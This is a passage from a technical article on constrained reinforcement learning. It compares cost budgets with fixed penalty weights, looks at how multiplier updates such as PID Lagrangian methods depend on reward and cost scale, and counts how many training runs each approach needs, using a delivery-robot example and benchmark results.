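With 1,000 steps, an ε of one in 20,000 is enough to raise the cost by about 25, which would double the cost of a policy that only just met a limit of 25. Real changes usually raise it much less, since one skid seldom ruins the rest of an episode. But the bound grows with the square of the episode length, so a slight change in physics can matter more in a long episode.

Measured evidence is thin. The tests by Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues come closest, but they don't isolate the change in physics.

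One precaution is to train with a tighter limit than the real one. Spoor and colleagues raise this idea for a different reason, which is that training runs vary, so a method whose average cost is within the limit still produces individual agents that exceed it. If the delivery robot trains on a dry floor with a budget of 2, it can alternate one day of B with two days of C. It then averages 60 points a day instead of 80, and on a wet floor it averages exactly 4 contacts. The designer has to guess how much worse conditions might get, and the robot gives up an average of 20 points on every dry day.

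### Where the benchmark limits came from

The budgets in the main benchmarks mostly didn't come from a designer's view of acceptable harm, as they are supposed to. Ray and colleagues call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter" and give no reason for choosing 25. Ji and colleagues then used 25 for every task they tabulated, although plain PPO's cost on those tasks ranges from 32.7 to about 960. Spoor and colleagues write that people often set the limit to an arbitrary value, and the limits they recommend differ by task.

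The choice of limit affects how algorithms rank. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, any agent that exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that meets it. When Ji and colleagues had the Point robot look for goals with a limit of 25, constrained policy optimization earned 20.5 points at a cost of 27.4. It therefore ranks below CUP, which earned 12.0 points at a cost of 18.2. Nobody has explained why a cost of 25 should be acceptable but 27.4 should not.

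Other limits come from watching an unconstrained agent. According to Roy and colleagues, the researchers behind one 2020 method ran PPO without any limit to see what costs were typical before picking their thresholds. Similarly, Safety-Gymnasium's developers set each robot's speed limit at half the maximum speed that PPO reached after a million training steps, according to the documentation page *Safe Velocity*. Each step above the limit has a cost of 1, no matter how far the robot exceeds it.

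The robots in these tasks earn reward mainly by moving fast, so a robot that keeps to half of PPO's top speed should earn very roughly half of PPO's reward. The 45% loss of reward for PPO with a multiplier may therefore mostly reflect the choice of a 50% speed limit, rather than how well the algorithm trades reward for safety.

How far the invariance proof applies also depends on how the limit was set. A speed limit written into the environment is a fixed number, so rescaling the rewards does not change it. But if the developers repeated their procedure for a new reward function that made PPO run at 6 metres per second instead of 4, the limit would rise from 2 to 3. When a designer derives each new budget from an unconstrained agent in this way, the amount of harm allowed depends on the rewards, as it does with a fixed weight.

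## How reward scale affects a learned multiplier

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy within a budget, but it makes the optimal multiplier ten times larger. Training finds that policy by moving the multiplier from a starting value to the optimal one, so it can become much slower or never settle if the designer keeps the old training settings.

### The delivery robot with unchanged settings

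The basic update is λ ← max(λ + η(J_C − d), 0). With a budget d of 4, a step size η of 0.5 and a starting multiplier λ of 0, the delivery robot tries A twice and then stays with B. The table shows the same run with other reward scales.

| Rewards | Step size | Multiplier in each round | Policy in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0, 3, 6, 6, … | A, A, B, B, … |
| × 10 | 0.5 | 0, 3, 6, …, 33, 36, 36, … | A for 12 rounds, then B |
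| × 0.1 | 0.5 | 0, 3, 1.5, 0, 3, … | A, C, C, A, C, … |
| × 10 | 5 | 0, 30, 60, 60, … | A, A, B, B, … |
| × 0.1 | 0.05 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, … | A, A, B, B, … |

With rewards ten times larger, the multiplier has to pass 33.3 before the robot gives up A, and each round with A adds only 3. The robot exceeds its budget by 6 contacts in 12 rounds, or 72 contacts in all, instead of 12. The general rule follows from the update itself. Unless the multiplier hits its floor of zero, it always equals its starting value plus η times the total excess so far, so

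total excess during training = (final λ − starting λ)/η

If the multiplier starts at zero, the harm above the limit during training grows in proportion to the reward scale. The robot still ends up within the limit, but it bumps more people along the way.

With rewards ten times smaller, one round of A pushes the multiplier to 3, far above B's new range of 0.33 to 1, so the robot cycles through A, C and C and never uses B. Every third round has 10 contacts, but a designer who checked only the average would see nothing wrong, because each cycle averages exactly 4. The average reward is also a sixth lower than B's.

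### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

Control engineers would recognise the basic update as integral control, because the multiplier adds up past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add two more terms. Write e = J_C − d for the excess over the budget. After each round of training, their algorithm computes

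I ← max(I + e, 0)

λ = max(K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·max(J_C − previous J_C, 0), 0)

The proportional term, K_P·e, responds to the current excess. The integral term, K_I·I, is the old update with K_I as its step size. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, and is zero when the cost is falling. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains.

The extra terms matter because integral control tends to overshoot. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the heavy penalty then drives the cost far below it. The multiplier falls, the cost climbs again, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues show that the policy's parameters x then follow the equation of a damped oscillator, and that the proportional term adds to the damping:

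ẍ + (A + K_P ∇e∇eᵀ)ẋ + K_I·e∇e = 0

Here dots denote rates of change over training, ∇e is the gradient of the excess, and A is the problem's existing damping. The added matrix cannot reduce the damping.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" tested this on Doggo, the four-legged Safety Gym robot, in a cluttered goal task with a cost limit of 50. With integral control alone, raising the integral gain K_I made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but it also lowered the reward. On a button task, a high K_I made the penalty swing between its extremes. Adding a proportional gain K_P of 0.25 or 1 kept the cost fairly steady at any K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed relatively high up to about 0.1, so the usable range of K_I spanned a factor of about a thousand. This should also make the algorithm more tolerant of rescaled rewards,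 though rescaling changes the effect of both K_P and K_I.

### Which settings have to change

Suppose a run works well with the multipliers λ₀, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. After someone multiplies the rewards by ρ, the policy update follows ρ∇J_R − λ∇J_C. It points in the old direction only if every multiplier in the sequence is ρ times larger. The starting value therefore has to become ρλ₀. For the next value, the new gain K′ has to satisfy

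ρλ₀ + K′e = ρ(λ₀ + Ke)

so K′ = ρK. The same holds for all three gains, because each one multiplies a quantity measured only in units of cost.

Now suppose every cost is b times larger, and the designer raises the budget to bd. Each multiplier has to be b times smaller, while each excess is b times larger:

λ₀/b + K′be = (λ₀ + Ke)/b

so K′ = K/b². The gains need one factor of b because the multiplier has to shrink and another because the excess has grown. If both scales change, the starting value becomes ρλ₀/b and the gains become ρK/b².

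The second factor of b is easy to miss. If the robot's software starts to log three contacts for each touch, an operator might raise the budget from 4 to 12 but leave the step size at 0.5. The multiplier then goes 0, 9, 4.5, 0, and the robot cycles through A, C and C again. The right step size is 0.5/9, or about 0.056.

The factor also depends on where the software applies the scaling. If it multiplies costs by b in the policy update but compares the original costs with the original limit, the gains need to be divided by b only once. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 but don't specify where they apply it. Their gains could therefore be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 when copied into software without cost scaling.

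These rules keep the direction of each policy update the same, but the update's length grows with ρ. Many deep learning programs use an optimiser such as Adam, which largely cancels this growth by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients.

### Rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10

Stooke and colleagues tested the reward rule on PointGoal1, in which the Point robot looks for goals among hazards. The cost limit was 25. They used proportional and integral control with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001, started the multiplier at 0, and trained with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

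With the gains unchanged, multiplying the rewards by ten made the agent behave as if the gains were ten times smaller, and dividing the rewards by ten made it behave as if the gains were ten times larger. The three runs' multipliers were almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, except that the one for the largest rewards was still rising towards its final value.

Further runs on the same task, with integral control alone, tested the rule directly by scaling the gain K_I and the rewards by the same factor. Training looked the same with K_I = 0.1 and rewards × 10, with K_I = 0.01 and the original rewards, and with K_I = 0.001 and rewards × 0.1. This comparison is based on the shape of the learning curves, not on a numerical measure of their agreement.

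### Weighting by the ratio of gradient lengths

To avoid retuning the gains, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient at every update so that it is as long as the reward gradient. The policy then follows

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖

where the double bars mean the length of a gradient. Suppose the reward gradient has length 6 and the cost gradient length 2, so that β is 3. After someone multiplies the rewards by ten, the lengths are 60 and 2, and β becomes 30. Both terms of the update are now ten times longer, and its direction at any given λ is the same as before. The excess e doesn't involve rewards at all, so the gains produce the same multipliers, and those multipliers have the same effect on the policy.

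With this weighting, the three PointGoal1 runs learned almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales. The curves probably differ slightly because larger rewards still produce larger updates, and because the networks that estimate reward and cost share parameters with the policy, through which the reward scale can still affect it. Runs with other gains and in other environments, including the cluttered Doggo task, gave similar results.

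Stooke and colleagues also tried a ratio that compares how far the policy would move, in KL divergence, when learning from reward alone versus cost alone. This worked too, but the curves matched less closely than with gradient lengths.

Even with the weighting, the algorithm still depends partly on cost units. If costs and the budget are b times larger, β becomes b times smaller and cancels the change in the policy update, so the starting multiplier can stay the same. But the excess over the budget is still b times larger, so the gains have to be divided by b. Dividing the excess by the budget before the multiplier update would remove this dependence.

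Under this weighting, the optimal multiplier should arguably be 1. At the best policy whose cost equals the budget, no small change can raise the reward without raising the cost, so the reward gradient is λ* times the cost gradient. The weighting gives the two gradients the same length, so they cancel at λ = 1. Stooke and colleagues therefore call 1 an obvious starting value, though they started at 0 in this test.

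Spoor and colleagues, who rescaled the cost's influence in a similar way, found that the optimal weight still ranged from 0.07 to 7.95 across eight tasks with two cost limits each. One possible reason is that training estimates the reward and cost gradients from small samples, and the noise makes both estimates longer, which changes the ratio of their lengths. Whatever the cause, the rescaling handles changes in reward units better than changes in task.

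### Other ways to remove the units

Dividing by 1 + λ limits the length of the policy update but not the ratio of reward to cost. OmniSafe uses this division, and Stooke and colleagues used it in all their experiments. Changing the reward scale still altered training dramatically in their PointGoal1 runs, so the division doesn't remove the sensitivity to reward scale.

**Softmax-normalised multipliers.** A softmax turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Roy and colleagues normalise their multipliers this way. With one cost, training adjusts a number z, and the reward and the cost get the weights

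1/(1 + exp(z)) and exp(z)/(1 + exp(z))

The ratio of the cost weight to the reward weight is exp(z), so z is the logarithm of an ordinary multiplier. Multiplying the rewards by ρ shifts the right value of z by ln ρ, which is about 2.3 for a factor of ten. If the algorithm adds K·e directly to z, where e is the constraint error, the gain K can stay the same when the rewards are rescaled.

For the delivery robot, the highest multiplier that leads to B is three times the lowest at every reward scale, so the range is always 1.1 wide on the logarithmic scale. A step small enough to land in this range at one reward scale will also be small enough at any other. With K = 0.1 and z starting at 0, the robot uses A for three rounds before it settles on B, and for six rounds after the rewards grow tenfold. With the ordinary update, it used A for two rounds and twelve rounds, respectively.

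**Solving for the multiplier at every step.** Constrained Policy Optimization carries no multiplier over from one update to the next. For each update it looks for the parameter change x that solves

maximise ∇J_R·x subject to e + ∇J_C·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the budget. The second limits how far the policy moves, with H measuring the change in KL divergence. Solving this problem also gives the multiplier. Multiplying the rewards by ρ multiplies the objective by ρ for every x, so the best x stays the same. Multiplying the costs and the budget by b multiplies both sides of the first condition by b, so the best x again stays the same. The method has no starting value, gain or cap to adjust.

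The method's weakness is that its predictions are approximate. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran it on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average costs were 26.9, 27.4, 25.0 and 33.3, compared with 22.0, 26.8, 24.1 and 25.8 for PPO with a multiplier. The method also needs more computation per update.

**Separate KL limits.** Multi-objective MPO, a method from DeepMind, first works out how the policy would change for each objective on its own. For objective k, with estimated returns Q_k, the improved action probabilities are

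q_k(a) ∝ π(a)·exp(Q_k(a)/T_k)

The algorithm sets the temperature T_k so that the KL divergence between q_k and the current policy π equals a chosen limit ε_k. It then trains the policy to imitate all the q_k at once. Suppose two actions are equally likely under π and one is worth 2 points more. With ε_k = 0.1, the temperature is about 2.1, and the better action's probability rises to 72%. If the gap were 20 points, the temperature would be 21 and the probability would still be 72%.

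The limits ε_k have no reward or cost units, much like the weights in GRPO when each signal is standardised separately. But they set how much influence each objective has rather than how much harm is acceptable, so the resulting cost can still differ between tasks, as it does with a fixed weight.

The table gives the changes that each method needs to keep its old behaviour.

| Method | Rewards × 10 | Costs and budget × 10 |
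|---|---|---|
| Basic or PID update, with or without division by 1 + λ | Starting value and gains × 10 | Starting value ÷ 10, gains ÷ 100 |
| Softmax, updating z directly | Starting value + 2.3 | Starting value − 2.3, gain ÷ 10 |
| Weighting by gradient lengths | None | Gains ÷ 10 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | None | None |
| Multi-objective MPO (no budget) | None | None |

### Starting values and gains in practice

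Belouadah and colleagues used the same starting multiplier, 0.001, and the same learning rate, 0.035, for PPO with a multiplier on all nine tasks. They also ran a version with a PID update. The table gives the return and cost from five seeds on six of these tasks, each with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Basic update | PID update |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 |
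| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 |
| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 |

The PID update did as well or much better on the running tasks and lost most of the reward on the navigation tasks. One set of gains may have suited only the running tasks. It is unclear whether reward units explain the difference. The running robots earn far more points, but Belouadah and colleagues worked in OmniSafe, which can standardise reward advantages, and they don't list the PID gains among their training settings.

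Their own method, CSPO, keeps the basic update and adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over budget. The effective multiplier is

λ + α·max(e, 0)/‖∇e‖²

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The correction comes from the shortest step that would bring the policy back to its limit, and α sets what fraction of that step to aim for. Where a small change of policy has a large effect on cost, the gradient is long and the correction is gentle. Belouadah and colleagues describe CSPO as "comparatively robust" to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. This is plausible, because the correction responds to an excess at once, even if the multiplier is still far too small.

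The correction does not depend on cost units, because multiplying e by b multiplies ‖∇e‖² by b², which leaves a factor of 1/b that cancels the factor of b in the cost gradient. But the correction does depend on reward units. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough update lowers the cost whenever the excess is greater than roughly G_R·G_C/α, where G_R and G_C are upper bounds on the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. If rewards are ten times larger, the guarantee requires ten times the excess. They chose α by type of task, 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation, and propose as an alternative setting it to the excess divided by the budget, up to a maximum of 1.

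### The cap on the multiplier

Many programs cap the multiplier. If the cap is too low, the multiplier stays at the cap and acts as a fixed weight that is too small to enforce the budget. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the cap can matter. Its agents learn only from a fixed set of recorded experience. During training, the algorithm repeatedly chooses from a few multipliers between 0 and a cap, favouring those that suit the current policy's cost.

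The experiments used caps of 2, 5 and 10 on eight simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 5 and three seeds. In four of the tasks, a robot earns reward for circling while it stays inside a safe region. The table gives reward on a normalised scale, then cost as a multiple of the limit, so any cost above 1 exceeds the budget.

| Task | Cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.82 / 7.20 | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.01 |
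| CarCircle | 0.75 / 8.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 0.79 / 13.32 | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.37 / 0.00 |
| AntCircle | 0.58 / 0.25 | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.04 |

With a cap of 2, the drone's cost was more than 13 times the limit. Five of the eight tasks exceeded their budgets at this cap, and none did at 5 or 10. Raising the cap from 5 to 10 reduced the drone's reward by about a quarter, although its cost at 5 was already well within the limit. The cap, too, therefore works well only within a certain range.

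By the rescaling rule, multiplying rewards by 2.5 while keeping a cap of 5 has the same effect as lowering the cap to 2. Changing the units of reward on DroneCircle could therefore turn a safe configuration into one that exceeds its limit thirteenfold, even though the budget stays the same.

A cap on the multiplier is harmless only if it is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. Chemingui and colleagues argue that a cap loses nothing, because any solution with a positive multiplier is also a solution with a multiplier of 1. The delivery robot is a counterexample. B is the solution for a budget of 4 at any multiplier from 3.33 to 10, but at a multiplier of 1 the robot prefers A, which scores 90 to B's 76.

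### Replacing the learning rate

With the ordinary Lagrangian, a designer can't avoid gains by computing the best multiplier directly, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is the one that minimises λ(d − J_C). It is zero if the cost J_C is below the budget d, and the largest allowed value if the cost is above it. An algorithm that followed this rule would jump between no penalty and the maximum penalty whenever the cost crossed the budget.

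Their method changes the expression so that the answer varies smoothly. Between zero and the cap, the multiplier satisfies

λ = K(J_C + m − d)

where m is a second average of the cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, and K is a constant (the paper calls it β). The algorithm finds λ by a simple numerical search after each batch of experience. If every episode has the same cost, m equals J_C, and the penalty begins once the cost passes half the budget.

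On the speed-limited Ant task with a limit of 25, PPO with a multiplier was over budget in 38.7% of updates, compared with 6.7% for the new method. On Walker2d, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The new method's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO's, so a steadier multiplier doesn't explain the steadier costs. Much of the gain probably comes from starting the penalty early. On Ant, a version with the same smoothing that waited for the weighted cost to pass the full budget was over the limit in 52.9% of updates, and one that always used half the budget as its threshold was over in 24.8%.

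Yu and colleagues also report that in all 18 HASARD settings (six tasks at three difficulty levels each), their method earned the highest reward among those that met the budget. Some of this gain may come from other parts of the training code. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, their agent earned 19.46, while plain PPO, which has no safety limit, earned 9.68 in the archived runs they used for comparison.

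The method uses K in place of a learning rate for the multiplier. Multiplying the rewards by ρ requires multiplying K, the cap and the temperature used in the weighted average by ρ, and multiplying costs by b requires dividing K by b². A wrong K also has more lasting effects than a wrong learning rate, because the multiplier depends only on the latest batch and can settle at a value that is too low. The basic update adds up past excess costs and keeps raising the multiplier until the robot meets its budget.

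Suppose the delivery robot uses this method with K = 1. While it follows B, the multiplier is 1 × (4 + 4 − 4) = 4, which is within B's range, so the robot stays with B. With rewards ten times larger, the robot needs a multiplier of at least 33.3 to switch away from A. A's 10 contacts produce a multiplier of only 10 + 10 − 4 = 16, so the robot keeps making 10 contacts a round for as long as training lasts. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term in their update because a steady violation can remain without it.

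Yu and colleagues prove that, if the cap is high enough, the excess where the method settles is at most about Δ/(Kσ). Here σ is how far some reference policy stays below the budget, and Δ is the most extra reward any policy could earn over that one. Δ grows with the reward scale, so this limit on the excess does too. They tested values of K from 0.1 upwards on Ant, and every final cost stayed below 25. Unless the software standardises the reward advantages, multiplying the rewards by ten would be like lowering K from 0.1 to 0.01, which is below the range they tested.

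## How much tuning each approach takes

Most methods in the previous section have settings that the designer must choose. A budget saves work only if these settings take fewer training runs to find than a penalty weight does, or if they keep working when the rewards or the task change.

### Counting training runs

The number of fixed weights a designer has to try depends on how they search. The delivery robot picks B at weights from 3.33 to 10, a range that spans a factor of three. If the designer knows only that the right weight lies between 0.1 and 100, they can try eight weights evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each is 2.7 times the one before, so at least one falls in the range where the robot picks B. With seven, the closest values are 3.16, which is too low, and 10, where B and C tie.

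Bisection takes fewer runs. The designer trains at both ends and then at the geometric midpoint of whatever interval remains:

1. At 0.1 the robot picks A, so the weight is too low.
2. At 100 it stays home, so the weight is too high.
3. At 3.16 it still picks A.
4. At 17.8 it picks C.
5. At 7.5 it picks B.

Bisection relies on a higher weight always giving a lower cost, but noisy training results don't always follow this pattern. It also works poorly with several penalties, because changing one weight affects the other costs. A full grid with g values for each of K penalties takes g^K runs, so seven values mean 7 runs for one penalty, 49 for two and 343 for three. Repeating each run with several random seeds multiplies these totals by the number of seeds.

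A cost budget also takes tuning. The limit needs none if it comes from a real requirement, but a designer who sets it by watching an unconstrained agent needs at least one run to do so. The multiplier needs a starting value and a step size, and trying every combination of four values of each takes 16 runs. If the finished policy breaks its limit, the designer has to train again. But one step size can serve several constraints if their costs share a unit, as indicator costs do, so the number of runs need not grow with the number of constraints, K.

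The table shows how many more runs the delivery robot would need after a change if the designer always bisects from scratch and the multiplier's settings still work.

| What changes | Runs with a fixed weight | Runs with a budget |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards, by a known factor | 1, after rescaling the weight | 1, after rescaling the multiplier's settings |
| The district | 5 | 1 |
| The acceptable number of contacts | 5 | 1 |

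A budget has the advantage when rewards or tasks change in ways that arithmetic can't correct, which excludes a known change of units. If a budget takes 16 runs for the first district and one for each later district, it has taken 19 runs after four districts, compared with 20 for a penalty weight.

Runs can also differ in length. If a run with a budget takes 10 million steps and a run with a fixed weight takes 3 million, the budget approach requires more total steps until the thirtieth district.

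A sweep of weights also shows the trade-off curve, which a single run with a budget does not. In the comparison by Spoor and colleagues, the sweep took 2,000 of the 2,480 training runs, but it can supply a weight for any cost limit it covers. A designer who doesn't yet know which limit to set may want the curve anyway.

### Seven values for each penalty

Roy and colleagues tried every combination of penalty weights on a navigation task with a marker, forbidden ground and an energy supply. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and a little for getting closer, and lost a fixed number of points for each step on which it broke a requirement. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained each agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

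| Requirements | Runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker 90% of the time | 7 | Most weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| The same, and stay off lava 99% of the time | 49 | 2 |
| Both, and keep enough energy 99% of the time | 343 | 0 |

With only the first requirement, all seven agents looked at the marker often enough. Looking at a marker barely interferes with walking to a goal, so a wide range of weights worked. Lava lies in the agent's way, and once its penalty was added, only two pairs of weights worked: 0.1 for looking and 2 for lava, or 0.25 for looking and 1 for lava. An engineer who had first tuned the looking penalty to any value above 0.25 would have found no lava weight on the grid that worked with it. Tuning one penalty at a time takes far fewer runs than a full grid, but it would often have failed here.

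The 343 runs used about a billion steps and produced nothing usable. A working combination may still exist between the grid points. Each combination was run only once, so with another random seed the two successes might have occurred at different combinations. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a smarter search can reduce the amount of tuning.

Their constrained method gave the agent limits instead of weights. It handled each of five requirements on its own, including a speed limit and a limit on jumping, in 3 million steps. With all five at once and 10 million steps, the agent met every limit and failed to learn the navigation task at all. Getting past this took several additions:

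- **Normalised multipliers.** In a test with an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, an ordinary multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed. With the softmax, training stayed stable.
- **A success constraint.** The agent also had to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes, which gave it a reason to leave policies that were safe and useless.
- **A bootstrap.** While the agent falls short of that success rate, the success multiplier rises, and the algorithm applies it to the main reward whenever it exceeds the reward's own weight. The agent can then learn from the small rewards for progress as well as from the rare event of reaching the goal.
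- **More information.** The agent could observe how often it had broken each requirement so far in the episode and how much time remained.

With these additions the agent met all five limits and reached its goal. The comparison with the grid is not exact, because the penalised agents had no success constraint. The plain multiplier also failed when it faced several requirements, so some of the improvement comes from help with exploration and not from the automatic weights. The constrained agents with five limits also trained for more than three times as long. The count leaves out the tuning of the constrained method, because Roy and colleagues mention preliminary experiments on how often to update the multipliers but do not say how many they ran.

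They then moved to a much larger world with buildings, mountains and jump-pads, and changed these settings:

| Setting | First environment | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| Time not looking at the marker | 10% | 10% |
| Time off the ground | 40% | 40% |
| Time with low energy | 1% | 1% |
| Time in lava | 1% | 0.1% |
| Episodes that reach the goal, at least | 99% | 80% |
| Starting value of each multiplier parameter | 0.02 | 0.02 |
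| Multiplier learning rate | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| Steps between multiplier updates | 2,000 | 1 |

Three of the five limits carried over unchanged. The learning rate fell by a factor of 600, but this was largely offset by updates becoming 2,000 times as frequent. The optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update, so the multipliers could move only about three times as fast per step as before. The agent needed up to 50 million steps in this world and met its four behavioural limits.

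Roy (2024) returned to the question of effort in his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. He concedes that each constrained training run takes longer because the weights have to adapt along the way, but argues that avoiding several rounds of reward design more than makes up for it. He therefore recommends constraints as the default. This is a judgement from experience, and the thesis discussion gives no count of hours or runs to support it.

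### Eight weights on five robots

In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty weight that would work on five robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer). Their text lists eight distinct weights from 0.00001 to 100, each ten times the last, with 1 listed twice. Each robot had to keep its average motor torque below 0.4, where 1 is the maximum. Training lasted a million steps.

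They conclude that no weight worked well for all the tasks. Weights of 0.1 and below usually gave high reward but too much torque, and weights of 1 and above usually gave less torque but poor performance. The tested weights are too far apart to prove that no single weight works for every task. When weights are spaced ten times apart, a working range that spans a factor of three, like the delivery robot's, has about a 48% chance of containing one of them.

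The learning method is a second reason for caution, because ordinary PPO might have responded differently to the same penalty weights. A population of networks controlled the robot, an evolutionary algorithm kept the networks with the highest reward, and a separate agent learned from the experience they gathered. Only that agent's reward included the penalty, so the data came mostly from networks that ignored torque. With large weights, the violations on HalfCheetah fell and then rose.

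In their final comparison, Hu and colleagues tested a fixed weight of 0.001 on all five robots against two methods that adjust a multiplier in the usual way and their own method, which also considers torque when it ranks the population. The fixed weight and the two ordinary multiplier methods each met the limit only on Ant. The new method met it on Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, but not on HalfCheetah or Walker2d.

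The multiplier's settings probably explain part of that. It started at 0.001 with a step size of 0.00001. The excess torque can't exceed 0.6, so if the multiplier updates once per episode, a million steps on HalfCheetah, or 1,000 episodes, can raise it by at most 0.006. It would have stayed in the range of weights that had already proved too small for the whole run. The budget was clear, and the algorithm could in principle enforce it, but only with a much larger step size.

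### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They criticize penalties on the whole cost but exempt penalties on the excess above a limit, like those of Wolf and colleagues.

Their first reason is that sometimes no weight works. In their example, rewritten here as a reward to maximise, x lies between 0 and π/2, the reward is −cos x, the cost is sin x and the cost limit is, say, 0.5. The best choice within the limit is x = π/6, with a reward of −0.87. With a weight λ on the cost, the score −cos x − λ sin x is always highest at one end of the range. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2 and a cost of 1, twice the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0 and no cost.

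This objection matters less in reinforcement learning when the limit applies to average cost. An agent that picks either end with equal probability, like the coin flip between A and B, has an average cost of 0.5 and an average reward of −0.5, which beats the best single choice. The objection still applies when each episode has to stay within the limit, or when training can't produce such a mixture. A multiplier doesn't automatically solve the example either. The plain update oscillated or got stuck at an end, and Ramirez and colleagues needed a proportional term with strong damping to reach the right answer.

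Their second reason is the cost of tuning, which they illustrate with two experiments. In one, they trained a small image classifier that could keep at most 50% of its connections. Bisection took seven runs:

| Run | Weight | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

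Ramirez and colleagues stopped when the result was within one percentage point of the target, so the last model is slightly over the limit. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in every run, though a test on new images might have revealed a loss. A designer who needed a model with at most half its connections could have stopped at the second run, which was well under that limit and had no measurable loss in training accuracy. It took seven runs to get close to a particular level, but the requirement only sets an upper limit.

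The other experiment gives stronger evidence. A simple classifier of 400 points had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes for a multiplier: zero, and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100. No weight came within a percentage point of 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next, 2.15, gave 75%. Fifteen of the step sizes reached the target, and they ranged from 0.00215 to 100, a factor of more than 46,000. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the weight that met the target most closely.

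They concede that a finer sweep may find a weight that works between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier settled at 1.83 in nearly every successful run, so bisection would probably find such a weight in a few more tries. The working ranges do differ in width, but this problem is easy for a multiplier because the algorithm measured the constraint exactly at each of 10,000 steps. In reinforcement learning the cost estimate is noisy, and the usable gains in the tests by Stooke and colleagues spanned a factor of about a thousand.

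The third reason to prefer a budget is that others can more easily tell when it has been relaxed. Raising a limit from 4 contacts to 8 is a visible change that they can question, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes a safety requirement but can look like routine tuning. This advantage holds even where a budget takes as much tuning as a weight.

### Where a fixed penalty is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues also present arguments for penalties. One is that many quantities are preferences with no clear threshold, so a limit would draw a sharper line than the problem has. They accept this, and advise using penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. The benchmarks in this field weaken the case for budgets more than that advice suggests, because a cost limit of 25 that nobody derived from a real need is also a preference.

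A fixed penalty is also convenient because it gives the designer one score to maximise with standard software. Ramirez and colleagues reply that multipliers keep most of this convenience, and they measured the extra time at 5.2% for the probability task and 1.6% for the classifier with fewer connections. These figures don't carry over to reinforcement learning, where a constrained method usually trains an extra network to predict each cost. Roy and colleagues used a separate network for every requirement, plus one more for the success constraint.

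A third argument is that moderate tuning of a penalty often produces an acceptable result. Roy and colleagues' first grid supports this, since all seven weights met the requirement. Their second and third grids show that this quickly stops being true when requirements conflict with the task or with each other.

The last two arguments are that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit met in training may be broken on new data. Both apply to penalties as well. However, Ramirez and colleagues admit that the remedies for oscillation and noise have settings of their own, and that having to retune them for each new problem discourages people from adopting constraints. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, varied the safety-specific settings of several constrained methods in runs of 500 million steps. Changing these settings changed the reward by a factor of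 at most about 2.5. For example, P3O's reward on a reaching task ranged from 31.4 to 76.5 depending on its starting penalty factor. This effect is much smaller than the collapse between neighbouring weights in some of the earlier sweeps, but it is enough to change which method looks best.

### Unequal tuning in published comparisons

Studies that compare the two approaches rarely tune both equally. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) did tune both, for an agent that has to complete a task on a map without breaking its rules. It tried six penalties from 0.1 to 1, and for the multiplier it tried a grid of cost limits and four step sizes, with three seeds.

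| Study | Penalty weights | Settings for the budget |
|---|---|---|
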